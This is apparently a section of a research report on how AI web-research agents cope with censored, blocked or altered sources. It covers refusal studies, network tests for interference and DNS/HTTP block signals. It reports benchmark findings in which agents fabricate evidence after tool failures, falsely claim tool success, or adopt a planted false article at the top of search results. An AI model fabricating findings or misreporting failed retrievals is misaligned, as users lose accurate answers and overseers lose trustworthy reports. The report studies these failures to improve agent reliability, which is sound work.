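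Osmonbekov reports that Gemini 3 Pro refused three of the five requests for flyers about Xi, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material. American companies can evidently build models that don't make this distinction, and two models from the same company can behave differently.

The Oversight Board couldn't determine why the answers differed. Some models cited local law. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, mentioned Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy. Others cited a general policy against criticizing named leaders and then criticized Trump. A model's explanation of a refusal doesn't reliably show why it refused. Training data, deliberate restrictions and concern for protesters' safety are all plausible causes. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, they often mentioned danger to the user and seldom praised the government.

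Meta declined to comment to Fortune on the findings, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond. Anthropic has separately reported that Claude scored 94% on the company's own test of political even-handedness. A model could do well on such a test and still treat foreign leaders unequally if the test doesn't cover them.

The Board's percentages are only indirect evidence about research agents, because a model that won't write a flyer against Xi may still report accurately what his critics say.

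### What web retrieval can correct

None of these studies compared answers to the same questions with web search on and off, so it is unknown how much searching would correct the models' errors. The kinds of error they found do suggest where it would help.

Retrieval should help most with missing or invented facts. For example, an agent that opens a biography of Liu Xiaobo doesn't have to rely on a model's false description of him as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers to Pan and Xu's questions were completely inaccurate, which is a rough upper limit on the share that retrieval could correct in this way. The actual share would be lower if the model misread a source or its training led it to repeat the false version anyway. Retrieval can also correct an answer based on the wrong country's rules if the agent has the user's location and searches for the right law.

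Retrieval helps much less with refusals. DeepSeek refused about 36% of the same questions. A model that refuses before it searches never gets the evidence, and one that searches first can still refuse to answer. A better source wouldn't have changed Claude's refusal to write a flyer, because the request didn't depend on a missing fact.

Slant is harder to predict because a page with contrary evidence can correct a one-sided answer, but the same model writes the search queries, chooses which pages to open and decides what to include. The language of the question also affects which sources a search returns. An agent that searches only in Simplified Chinese may find the same kind of text that slanted the model. Excluding state media from the results wouldn't fully solve this, since most of the state-scripted text in CulturaX came from other websites.

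## What missing or false evidence does to an agent's answer

An agent can reach the right answer from very few pages if they are a fair sample of what people have published. Suppose newspapers publish ten articles about the chemical plant fire, and eight mention deaths. If random faults take eight articles offline, the agent reads the other two. The chance that neither mentions a death is 2/10 × 1/9, or about 2%. If a censor instead removes the eight articles that mention deaths, the agent still reads two, but neither mentions a death.

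The two remaining articles agree because both passed the same filter. They would agree however many people had died, so their agreement doesn't confirm the death toll, though it can appear to. Searching the same index again would only return more articles that passed the filter. Bing's Chinese filter works similarly, limiting searches for many sensitive names to one list of mostly state-approved sites.

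### What an empty search is worth

A filter also changes what an agent should conclude when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an event happened. If it did, the number of reports an agent would find follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with an average of five. If it didn't, there are no reports.

Let *q* be the chance of finding nothing even though the event happened. For a Poisson distribution with an average of *λ* reports, *q* = e^(−λ). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the event happened after an empty search:

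P(event | no reports) = (0.5 × q) / (0.5 × q + 0.5 × 1) = q / (q + 1)

A filter that removes 90% of reports lowers the average from 5 to 0.5. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance that such a filter exists, *q* is a weighted average of the values with and without it.

| Situation | Chance of finding nothing if the event happened (*q*) | Probability that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | e^(−5) = 0.0067 | 0.0067 / 1.0067 = 0.7% |
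| Filter removes 90% of reports | e^(−0.5) = 0.6065 | 0.6065 / 1.6065 = 38% |
| 30% chance of such a filter | 0.7 × 0.0067 + 0.3 × 0.6065 = 0.1867 | 0.1867 / 1.1867 = 16% |

An agent that overlooks the filter would conclude that an event almost certainly didn't happen when there is a 38% chance that it did. An agent that sees even a 30% chance of filtering should consider the event more than 20 times as likely as it would if it ignored that possibility.

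Scarce evidence doesn't cause this error if the agent expects it to be scarce. If an obscure event produces only half a report on average without a filter, an empty search would also leave a 38% probability that it happened. The agent makes the error when it expects five reports but a filter lets through only half a report on average. In practice an agent has to guess these numbers, so the calculation is more useful for showing how much a possible filter matters than for giving an exact probability.

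### When the search results leave out the answer

Many search tools return their closest matches even when none of them answers the question, so an agent often doesn't get an empty list. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do in this situation. For each of 557 questions, they took an index of 21 million passages and deleted the Wikipedia articles that held the answer, along with any other passage that contained it. In one version of the test, the search tool then returned unrelated text as usual. In another, it returned a message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information.

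The table gives averages over two sets of questions. In the remaining runs, the agent answered correctly from memory or gave no answer.

| Agent | Declined (unrelated text) | Wrong (unrelated text) | Declined (message) | Wrong (message) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 82% | 94% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 62% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 50% | 57% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 41% | 3% | 40% |
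| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 51% | 4% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 96% | 1% | 94% |

When the tool returned unrelated text, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from that text. The message made the two Qwen models decline almost every question, but it had little effect on the two strongest Claude models, which answered from memory. They were right on 39% of the questions and wrong on slightly more. The true error rates may be somewhat lower, because the scoring software sometimes marked correct answers as wrong.

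Search-R1, a small model trained to search, often made up evidence. In 72% of its wrong answers after the message, its reasoning described a finding the tool never returned.

Censorship would be harder for these agents to handle than this test. The test questions covered established facts, which a model may remember from training. A model can't remember last week's news, and what it does remember may have the same slant as the filtered pages. The leftover text in the test was also irrelevant, whereas a censored index may still contain an approved article with the wrong answer.

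The message would also be hard to produce in practice. The researchers could send it every time because they had deleted the answers themselves. A simple detector they built, set to reject few good searches, sent the message to Qwen3-8B on only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other.

### When a page fails to load

A failed download is easier to notice than a missing search result, provided the agent gets an error. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested 7,293 pages with a simple fetcher from one location in October 2026. About 21.5% returned an explicit refusal. Of the pages that returned status code 200 (success), 20.9% lacked their main content and instead returned, for example, a bot check, a block notice, the site's homepage or an empty page frame that needed JavaScript to fill it. A language model labeled the pages, and a closer check of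 a sample suggested that the true share is somewhat lower than 20.9%.

A model that reads a response won't always recognize that it is unusable. When Zhang used Qwen3-32B to classify a sample, it identified 57% of the unusable responses but only a third of the empty page frames.

Bot checks and other unusable pages returned with status 200 can lead to false conclusions about sources. Zhang took claims that cited web pages had supported in 2023 and checked whether the pages still supported them. When every response with status 200 counted as the real page, 21.9% of the sources seemed to have stopped supporting their claims. Excluding the unusable responses reduced the figure to 5.8%. An agent that checked citations without excluding them would often wrongly conclude that a publisher had changed an article, when the agent had only received a bot check.

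Models respond much better to explicit errors. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and made every lookup fail. They counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value the lookup couldn't support or a false reason for not answering.

When the tool reported an error, none of the answers were dishonest. When it reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" instead of a value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest, though this includes answers that only repeated the placeholder as if it were the value. Sethi and colleagues tested databases, but a website that returns a block page with status 200 creates a similar problem. When they required the model to write whether the retrieval had succeeded before it answered, the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to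 0.9%.

When a user insists on a yes or no, an agent may give one that no page supports, even after a visible error. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had clearly failed, including failed attempts to retrieve web pages. The models claimed a success that hadn't happened in 22.8% of their answers. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85% for prompts that forced a choice and near zero for neutral ones. When the researchers asked for a report with separate fields for status, evidence, limitations and next action, false claims of success fell to 0.8% across all six models.

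Agents may also act without the evidence they need. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tested three agents on 43 cases and withheld one decisive record from each case. The agents still acted in about half of their completed runs (46.5% to 53.5%), though much less often than when they had the record.

Often the best response is to look for another source, but agents don't always do this. *PreFlect* (2026) describes a single example, in which an agent kept requesting a Wikipedia page after getting 403 errors, although its search results included news articles it could have opened. The experiments by Chandradevan, Sethi, Zhu and their colleagues can't show how often agents find a good substitute, because the researchers made sure none was available.

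A substitute source can also introduce bias. If an agent can't open an independent newspaper and uses a state news agency instead, its answer may be complete but give a different death toll. Unless the agent mentions the substitution, the user can't tell that the better source was unavailable.

### One false article at the top of the results

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how a single false source affects an agent. They used GPT-5 to create four small artificial internets, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites about invented laws, companies and events. They then wrote questions about this material and removed those that GPT-5 could answer without searching, leaving 587 questions.

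Each agent answered every question ten times under normal conditions and ten times with a false article at the top of its first search results. The true articles were still available, and the agent could use its search and reading tools for up to 100 rounds. Each agent had instructions to be skeptical and compare sources.

| Model | Correct, normal results | Correct, false article first |
|---|---|---|
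| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

People using the same search tool answered correctly 98% of the time without the false article and 93% with it. This test covered only 50 questions from one of the artificial internets, but it shows that people could still answer the questions when the false article was present. The agents hardly changed how much they searched. GPT-5's average rose from 6.45 tool calls to 6.61 with the false article, and the models' stated confidence remained high.

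Some agents stopped searching too early, while others read correct articles and still chose the false answer. One question asked for the maximum fine under an invented law. At least four articles gave the correct figure, $2.5 million. The false article gave $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist and called the correct figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and gave the same wrong answer. More searching would probably have helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5 already had the correct evidence and weighed it badly.

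These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones did no better in a similar test. *DRNOISE* (2026) gave agents 100 tasks in which they had to work out the answer from several business records, such as delivery logs and safety certificates. It then added one ordinary-looking summary that stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

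In this test, the false document shortened the search. GPT-5.4 made an average of 4.5 searches instead of 7.1, and it found a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. On 68 tasks, it switched from the right answer to the planted one. It had seen at least one true record in all 68 but a complete set in only ten. When the researchers gave it all the records directly, along with the false summary, it answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly. This suggests that incomplete searching caused many of the errors, although GPT-5.4 sometimes chose the false answer after seeing a record that disproved it.

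The test was hard partly because only the false document stated an answer outright. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, correct answers rose from 12 to 63.

Neither test reproduces censorship, because the true evidence was always available. A more careful agent could have found it and noticed that only one source supported the false claim. Under censorship, the true articles may be missing and most of the remaining ones may repeat the official version. An agent that accepts whatever most sources say would do well in the artificial internets but could give a wrong answer when searching a censored index.

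### When the evidence is in several languages

Searching in another language can sometimes get around a filter, because a government that controls the press in one language may have little influence over reporting in others. *COCOONBENCH* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can find and combine evidence across languages when none of it is censored.

The researchers built 200 tasks in which no single language covers all the clues. In one example, the agent has to identify the town of Čelinac from a church and a person. In the database behind the tasks, the church has a name in French but not in Serbian, and the person has one in Serbian but not in French. They asked every question in English, Chinese and a language connected to one of the clues. Ten models attempted the tasks with the same agent software and Google Search.

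Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average accuracy, at 69.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash had the lowest, at 33.8%. The researchers then looked for where each failed search went wrong, leaving out a few they couldn't classify.

| Where the search went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Never left the language of the question, or got stuck in English | 5.8% |
| Switched to the wrong language | 22.2% |
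| Used some of the needed languages but not all | 37.8% |
| Used all the needed languages but didn't find all the evidence | 32.3% |
| Retrieved a page or search result that identified the answer, but still answered wrongly | 1.9% |

Most agents switched languages, so telling them to search in more than one probably wouldn't be enough. They also need to work out which languages are likely to have the missing evidence. Successful searches typically reached a needed language by the fourth step, and unsuccessful ones by the sixth.

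Asking the question in a language connected to one of the clues made agents much more likely to use all the needed languages, but also more likely to follow a wrong one, and accuracy barely changed. About 81% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures occurred before it had used all the needed languages, while 55% of Kimi K3's occurred after it had used them but before it had found all the evidence.

These percentages depend on the route the researchers recorded for each task, which wasn't always the only one. Agents that used the needed languages but found none of the people, places or things recorded along that route still answered correctly 31% of the time. The tasks are also deliberately difficult puzzles, so an agent looking for foreign coverage of a major protest would probably have an easier time. Obscure subjects can be much harder. *HYPERBROWSECOMP* by Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) has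 423 questions written in 13 languages, and the best system answered only 31.7% correctly.

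## How an agent can test whether its sources have been blocked or altered

An agent that can't open a page, or doubts what it received, can run checks to narrow down the cause. The first two mostly use information the original request already produced. The later ones take more requests, more time or another network, so the agent should stop once it has enough evidence for the user's question.

| Check | Cost | What it can rule out |
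|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the step at which the request failed | Almost nothing, if the software keeps a log | Causes that act only at other steps |
| 2. Read the certificate | At most one extra connection | A false address, if the certificate is valid |
| 3. Repeat the request | Several requests over some hours | A brief outage |
| 4. Ask an independent resolver | One or two lookups | A fault or block in the first resolver |
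| 5. Send the request from a second permitted vantage point | Access to another network, which may keep a record of the request | A site that is down for everyone |
| 6. Open a dated archive copy | One or two requests | A page that never existed |
| 7. Compare the text of the copies | Some processing | Differences that appear between any two downloads |
| 8. Search in another language and another engine | Several searches and some translation | A gap limited to one language or one index |

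### The failed step and the certificate

Cloudflare's *A global assessment of third-party connection tampering* (2024) explains how the timing of a broken connection narrows down the cause. If the connection fails before the TCP handshake is complete, a filter is probably blocking by IP address, since it likely has only the addresses to go by. If the connection breaks right after the handshake, the filter has probably read the site's name. If it breaks after several packets of encrypted data, the cause is more likely to be an office filter or parental-control program that can decrypt the traffic than a national filter.

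Broken connections are common even without interference. About 20% of connections to Cloudflare close before any useful data passes. Some browsers open two connections at once and abandon the slower one, and closing a tab can produce a reset. In Peru, about half of connections matched a pattern that Cloudflare associates with tampering, but the likely explanation was mobile plans that give free access only to certain services.

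A recording of the packets can provide stronger evidence. TCP numbers the data in a connection, so a forged reset and the server's real reply may have the same sequence number. *ICLab* counted such a conflict as censorship, even without a successful control measurement, if one packet ended the connection and the other didn't. Duplicate packets alone don't prove censorship. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) notes that load balancers, which divide visitors among several servers, can also produce them.

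If the connection gets as far as TLS, the certificate is the most useful evidence. In *CERTainty*, Tsai, Kumar and colleagues (2023) collected the addresses that about 26,000 resolvers worldwide gave for 2,000 sites. They connected to those addresses from North America and checked whether each server's certificate came from a trusted authority and named the right site. They then compared the pages with known block pages.

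| Certificate | Pages matching a known block page | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted, names the right site | 0% | The real site or its CDN |
| Untrusted, names the right site | 86% | A filter posing as the site |
| Trusted, names another site | 10% | A false DNS answer leading to another company |
| Untrusted, names another site | 92% | A false DNS answer leading to a block page |

The 10% doesn't make a trusted certificate for another site weak evidence, because most of these cases came from Chinese resolvers that returned addresses belonging to companies such as Facebook, whose servers don't show Chinese block pages.

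A bad certificate can also result from the site owner's mistake. About 1.2% of the certificates that Tsai and colleagues got through trusted resolvers were invalid. Some of these belonged to American military sites, which use a certificate authority that most browsers don't trust. The agent should therefore check whether a control connection gets the same bad certificate.

An agent can also look up the certificate it receives in public logs. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities record the certificates they issue in these logs, which anyone can search. If a trusted authority issued a false certificate for news.example, the newspaper could find the certificate there and say it had never requested one. If the certificate the agent received isn't in any log, it may come from a company filter or from a state root certificate on the device, though a new certificate can take a while to appear.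 The logs help to identify the server but not to judge whether its text is true.

### Repeating the request

Because some filters keep blocking for several minutes after a reset, the agent should spread its attempts over several hours.

With a hosted agent, whose fetcher runs in the AI company's data center, even those attempts may not reach the website. AI services store some failed fetches and repeat the error after the page works again, which this report calls a remembered failure. Chen and colleagues put error pages on their own websites, repaired them and asked the services about them again:

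- Anthropic's service didn't request the repaired page again during the test, which lasted up to about 11 hours. Its answers kept describing the page as broken.
- OpenAI's service sent no new request for about 25 minutes. After that it fetched the working page, but in 70% of trials the answer still quoted the old error.
- xAI's service noticed the repair promptly after a 503 or 403 error but not after a 404.

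An agent that gets five errors in one afternoon may therefore be receiving the same stored error each time. Changing accounts may not help. All three services reused successfully fetched pages for other customers, even those calling from another country. If they share stored errors in the same way, an agent could change both account and country without triggering a new request to the site.

An agent can get around this by adding a meaningless item to the end of the address, such as "?check=2". All three services then treated the address as a new page and fetched it. Anthropic's service ignored some of marketers' tracking items, so the added item shouldn't resemble those. The application may have to supply the changed address, because Anthropic's tool can reject an address that hasn't already appeared in the conversation. Anthropic's API also lets developers request a fresh copy.

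Repeated failures cost money too. For a small page, a failed fetch used about as many input tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) as a successful one.

### Comparing resolvers, places and dates

An agent can compare its usual resolver's answers with those of a resolver run by a different organization, which it should reach over an encrypted connection so that equipment on the route can't forge the answer. If the two resolvers return different addresses, the cause may be a CDN rather than tampering. When Tsai and colleagues compared lookups with answers from trusted resolvers, 72% of those that looked suspicious led to a server with a valid certificate for the site. The comparison also missed about 10% of the false answers, often because the block page was on the same CDN as the real site. Connecting to each address and checking its certificate is more reliable than comparing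 the addresses.

DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures for DNS records, can expose a forged answer. A resolver that checks the signatures will reject the forgery because the forger doesn't have the site owner's key. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that the address is genuine. But most domain names have no signature, and an expired signature causes the same error as a forged answer. DNSSEC also can't supply the correct address if the real answer never arrives, and it does nothing against a filter that reads the SNI.

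When testing from a second vantage point, the agent should use the same software and send the two requests close together in time. Public measurement networks can sometimes supply this comparison. One is RIPE Atlas, a network of measuring devices hosted by volunteers. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (Nosyk, Tashiro and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network has more than 12,900 vantage points in 178 countries and produced over 1.3 billion results in one day. It also shows that existing measurements can help to study censorship. If somebody has already tested the site, the agent may not have to send a request that could expose its user.

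An agent can use a web archive to compare versions of a page over time. The Wayback Machine, for example, can show that an article existed on a certain date and what it contained. If two copies have different text, their dates show roughly when it changed. But the archive's crawler may have received a geoblocking notice or a bot check instead of the article, and website owners can ask for copies to be removed, so a missing copy doesn't prove that the page never existed.

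Once the agent has several copies, it can compare their main text, leaving out menus and advertisements. It should first download the page twice from the same place to see what changes every time, such as a list of recommended articles. It should also check numbers, names and dates separately, because changing "eleven people died" to "no people died" in a long article about a chemical plant fire would leave the two versions more than 99% identical.

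Suppose the agent has three copies of a newspaper article, one retrieved from the user's country, one from abroad and an older one from an archive. If both current copies report no deaths and the archived one reports eleven, the newspaper probably changed the article for everyone, which could be a correction or the result of pressure. If only the copy from the user's country reports no deaths, the website may serve a different version there, or something that can decrypt the connection may be altering the article in transit. An outdated cached copy could also explain the difference, so the agent needs to know when each copy was retrieved.

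The agent's own tools can also omit text. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's service read only the first half megabyte of a page, and that OpenAI's service rejected files labeled as XML, CSV or Markdown after downloading them. An agent that compares copies from different tools could therefore mistake a tool's limits for blocking or alteration.

The last check is to search again for other accounts of the same event. The agent should choose languages based on where the event happened and who was likely to report it. Switching to English isn't enough, because Zeng and colleagues found that neither English nor Chinese was the best language for questions across all models. A second search engine helps only if it has its own index, because some smaller engines buy their results from larger ones.

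### A page that fails in one country and loads in another

Suppose news.example/fire fails five times from a home connection in one country and loads five times from a home connection in another. The agent uses the same browser in both places, alternates between them and makes sure each request is new.

If five of the ten requests had failed at random, the chance that all five failures were in the first country would be 1 in 252 (0.4%), so a random fault on the website is a poor explanation. The page also clearly exists. The remaining possibilities include interference, geoblocking, a broken connection in the first country and a faulty CDN server handling that country's visitors. The agent can use what it received to help distinguish between them.

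Sometimes the lookup returns the right address and the TCP connection opens, but a reset arrives during the TLS handshake, just after the browser names news.example. This suggests that a filter is reading the site name in the SNI field. To test that, the agent can connect to the same address from the same network but name a harmless site, such as example.com. If the connection breaks only for news.example, the name is triggering the failure.

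The reset could come from the server itself, so the next test is to find where it originates. Each internet packet carries a limit on how many machines can forward it. A researcher can complete the TCP connection normally, then send the message naming news.example with a limit too low for it to reach the server. If a reset still arrives, equipment along the route probably sent it. Tsai and colleagues used similarly limited packets to confirm that the bad certificates they received came from the destination, not from something along the route.

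Even then, the agent doesn't know who owns the equipment or why it blocked the name. The block could come from security software on the home router, a national firewall, or a provider following a court order. If a test through another provider in the same country finds the same block, the user's own equipment isn't the only cause. To call the block censorship, the agent would still need evidence of an official order or a match with a filter that researchers have already tied to the state.

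If an agent requests news.example and gets a 403 "Forbidden" page over an encrypted connection with the site's valid certificate, the refusal almost certainly came from the website or its CDN. Tsai and colleagues got 403 pages with valid certificates from CDNs for 5.3% of their control requests.

Geoblocking is the most likely explanation, because the browser and the type of connection were the same in both countries. But the website may have flagged the first address as suspicious because of earlier abuse, for example, by someone else on that network. A request from another home in the same country would test this. The government could also have ordered the newspaper to refuse local readers. Status code 451 ("Unavailable For Legal Reasons") would support that, but only if the certificate is valid, because some commercial filters send the same code under their own certificates.

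If an agent requests news.example and the server presents Facebook's certificate, the DNS answer was probably false, and an independent resolver should give an address that works. If the certificate names news.example but comes from an unknown authority, a filter is probably impersonating the site. In either case, the agent shouldn't use the page or send it any passwords.

A hotel login system can also cause a certificate error, though it would affect other sites too until the user logged in. The newspaper might also have installed the wrong certificate on the CDN server for one region. That is less likely if several resolvers lead to different servers in the region and only the suspicious server lacks a valid certificate.

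### What a positive test is worth

A test that is usually right can still be wrong most of the time when it reports interference. This happens when interference causes only a small share of failures. Suppose it causes 2% of an agent's failed requests, and a test detects 90% of those cases but also gives a false alarm for 5% of the others. These numbers are only an illustration, but the same calculation applies to real rates. Out of 10,000 failures, the results would be:

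| | Interference | Other causes | Share that is interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Positive on one test | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Positive on two independent tests | 162 | 24.5 | 87% |

For one test, Bayes' rule gives:

P(interference | positive) = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.018 / 0.067 = 27%

After one positive test, the failure still probably has a cause other than blocking. A second positive test raises the probability of blocking to 87%, because only 5% of false alarms would test positive again by chance.

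This works only if the second test is independent, meaning that whatever causes an error in the first test doesn't make an error in the second more likely. Suppose half of the false alarms have a lasting cause, such as geoblocking, that triggers both tests. Then at least 245 innocent failures would test positive twice, and the probability of interference would be no more than 162 / (162 + 245), or about 40%. If the second result is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 27%.

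In practice, tests often share causes of error. Two requests may use the same resolver, faulty program or stored error, and two vantage points may both be in data centers that the website refuses. A better second test changes as many of these conditions as possible. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) combined a simple download program with OONI's test and counted only results on which the two consistently agreed over four months. This removes many brief faults and some program errors, but a website that refuses all automated visitors could still cause the same error in both tools.

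The probability that interference caused a failure also depends on the starting rate, which is the share of failures on the agent's network that interference causes. If that share is 30%, one positive result from the same test raises the probability to 89%. OONI's records for the same site and network can help estimate the starting rate, as long as the agent doesn't also count them as a separate test.

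A test's error rates are hard to measure because researchers seldom have a confirmed list of what a censor blocks. *ProtoScan* (2025), a study of censorship over IPv6, gives this as a basic limitation and adds that censorship is often intermittent, which makes it easy to confuse with network failures. An agent that reports an 87% chance that a source is censored would usually be claiming more precision than it has.

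### Differences between search results

When an agent compares search results from two countries, it has to allow for how much the results of identical requests vary, as the localization index does. In the study by Chen and Koudas, two identical requests to ChatGPT about nearby services shared only 23% of the businesses it recommended, so 23% is the baseline for judging the 4% shared by requests for two different places.

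An agent can apply this to a single question. Suppose it runs the same search four times from each of two countries. It calculates how much the sources overlap within each country and subtracts the overlap between the countries. It then repeats the calculation for each of the 34 other ways to split the eight sets of results into two groups of four. If the real split by country gives the largest difference of all 35, that would happen by chance only 1 time in 35, or 2.9%.

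Three searches from each of the two countries aren't enough. The six results can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the probability of getting a difference at least as large by chance can't fall below 10%. The agent should also alternate between the countries, because search results change over time, and avoid cached results.

The same method can show whether a particular source is missing. If a newspaper appears in 60% of repeated searches abroad, and the user's country makes no difference, each search in that country has a 40% chance of omitting it. Four independent searches there would all omit it with a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.6%.

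If results differ between countries by more than ordinary variation, that shows only that location matters, and localization could easily be the reason. To look for filtering, the agent can run harmless searches about the same area and check whether the results of sensitive searches differ much more between the countries. It can also search for the missing article's exact title. If the article appears abroad but never in the user's country, a low rank for the original question isn't enough to explain its absence, though a commercial or legal restriction might be.

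### What an agent can't detect from the inside

Some restrictions leave nothing for the agent to compare:

- **Removal at the source.** If a newspaper deletes or changes an article, every vantage point gets the same result. An earlier archive copy can reveal the change but usually not the reason for it.
- **Self-censorship.** If reporters avoid a subject because they fear punishment, there is no missing page. Foreign reporters or interviews with local ones may reveal the gap, but no network test can.
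- **An index filtered everywhere.** If a search engine removes a page worldwide, searches from different countries will agree. The agent needs an independent index or a direct link to discover the page.
- **Interception that the device trusts.** If the device trusts a government's or employer's root certificate, a local agent may notice an unfamiliar authority, but any comparison copies it downloads through the same connection could also be altered. A check from another device and network avoids this.

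Because of these limits, clean test results can only rule out the kinds of interference that the tests could have detected, and can't prove that the agent's evidence is complete.

### What the tool provider has to check

Many hosted agents can't carry out the first steps because they see only a short error message, such as Anthropic's "url_not_accessible". Chen and colleagues found that Google's error status for a failed page gave no cause at all. The model can search again or ask about an archive copy, but the company that runs its fetcher has to do the network checks. For each failed request, it would need to:

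1. Record the time, the country and type of network, and whether the result came from storage.
2. Record each DNS answer, the resolver that gave it and the result from an independent resolver.
3. Record whether the TCP connection opened and at what point it broke.
4. Check the certificate, and keep its issuer, the names on it and the reason for any error.
5. Keep the status code, the redirects and the number of bytes received, and note whether the text is incomplete.
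6. Make a fresh second attempt and, where the rules allow, one from another network.

Certificate checking is especially important because a fetcher that accepts any certificate could pass a forged page to the model. Chen and colleagues didn't test this but suggest doing so as a next step.

A provider can also test its own tools with a page whose contents it already knows. Chen and colleagues placed unguessable codes at different points in their pages and asked the services to repeat them. The missing codes showed that xAI's service cut off long pages and that none of the three fetchers they tested read text supplied by JavaScript. A provider could run this test daily from each of its networks, without involving a sensitive website or a user.

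Agents can already run parts of this procedure. Globalping, a network of thousands of measuring points, has a tool that lets AI assistants run DNS lookups, web requests and other tests from places they choose. Its announcement shows Claude comparing two resolvers and checking whether a site is reachable from an American data center. Voidly offers agents its records of blocking, though its website listed its live accessibility checks as paused while under review.

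Other systems use agents to plan internet measurements. *Towards an Agentic Workflow for Internet Measurement Research* (Ramanathan, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes ArachNet, which divides the work among four agents whose tasks range from breaking down the problem to writing the code. The paper tests ArachNet on questions about how well the internet withstands disruptions. *Airavat* (2026) adds checks on the method, because an agent can write code that runs without errors but produces wrong results. Its four case studies are also about internet measurement in general.

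None of these projects reports testing whether an agent can detect that its sources have been blocked or altered, and there appears to be no published evaluation of a complete system that does this. Such a test would need pages with known interference, pages with ordinary faults that look similar, and working pages. It would also have to count false alarms as well as missed cases, because an agent that blamed every failure on censorship would detect every block but usually be wrong.

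## How an agent should report blocked or altered sources

An agent can report a block most easily when a machine-readable signal identifies it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has defined such signals for web pages and DNS.

### Signals that identify a block

For web pages, HTTP status code 451 means that access was refused because of a legal demand (Bray, 2016, *An HTTP Status Code to Report Legal Obstacles*). The response should explain who made the demand, under which law, and which people and pages it covers. It should also include a "blocked-by" link identifying whoever carries out the block, which may be an internet provider rather than the website. The link doesn't identify the court or ministry behind the demand, so an agent has to look for that in the explanation.

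An HTTP 451 response doesn't show that the page exists, so an agent that gets one for news.example/fire shouldn't report that the newspaper published an article and a court banned it.

For DNS, Kumari, Hunt and colleagues, in *Extended DNS Errors*, define codes that a server can attach to its response. Five of them concern blocking:

| Code | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Forged Answer | The server gave a false answer for policy reasons, such as a legal obligation or malware filtering |
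| 15 | Blocked | The server's operator chose to block the name |
| 16 | Censored | Somebody other than the operator required the block |
| 17 | Filtered | The client asked the server to filter names like this one |
| 18 | Prohibited | The server doesn't accept requests from this client |

Other codes point to ordinary faults, such as an expired DNSSEC signature (7) or a resolver that can't reach any of the site's DNS servers (22).

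"Censored" here covers more than state censorship, because the outside party could be a private company. Servers may also use the codes loosely. Code 17 is for filtering that the client requested, but *DNS Filtering Transparency* (Nottingham and Adrian, 2026) uses it in an example about a legal request. An agent should therefore quote the code and any explanation, and not accuse anyone based on the code's name.

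The codes can also go missing, because servers drop them first when a response is too large, and a server that relays the response may leave them out. On an unencrypted lookup, anyone who can alter the traffic can add a code, so a censor could label its own block a network error.

None of these codes identifies the party responsible. *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS* (Wing, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) adds fields for the organization that filtered the name, its reason and a contact for complaints. The agent's software has to request these fields, and it must ignore them unless they arrive over encrypted DNS from a resolver whose identity it has verified. Numeric subcodes give exact reasons such as malware or phishing, but none applies to "Censored", so an agent would get at most a free-text explanation of a government-required block. The agent should quote that text as the resolver's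 claim and never follow it as an instruction.

This standard is nearly finished. The IESG (2026), the IETF's steering group, reports that a first round of final comments in May 2025 ended without consensus. The group approved a revised version on July 23, 2026, and as of September 11, the IETF's page for *Structured Error Data for Filtered DNS* (2026) listed it as waiting for an editor. The proposal from Nottingham and Adrian is at an earlier stage. It would let a resolver send the ID of an entry in a public database of legal blocks, such as Lumen, so an application could link to the details.

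### Why most blocks come without a signal

A resolver operator that blocks a site under a court order has a reason to announce the block. Nottingham points out in *DNS Filtering Details for Applications* that users who aren't told about the block mistake it for a technical fault and ask for support.

Censors usually have reason not to explain a block. An explanation would confirm that the site is on a list, identify who is responsible and encourage readers to look for a way around the block. Bray warns that some authorities may also forbid a company to disclose that it received a demand. And a network filter normally can't insert a 451 response into an encrypted connection. So the absence of a 451 isn't evidence that a page is unblocked.

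### What gets lost before the answer

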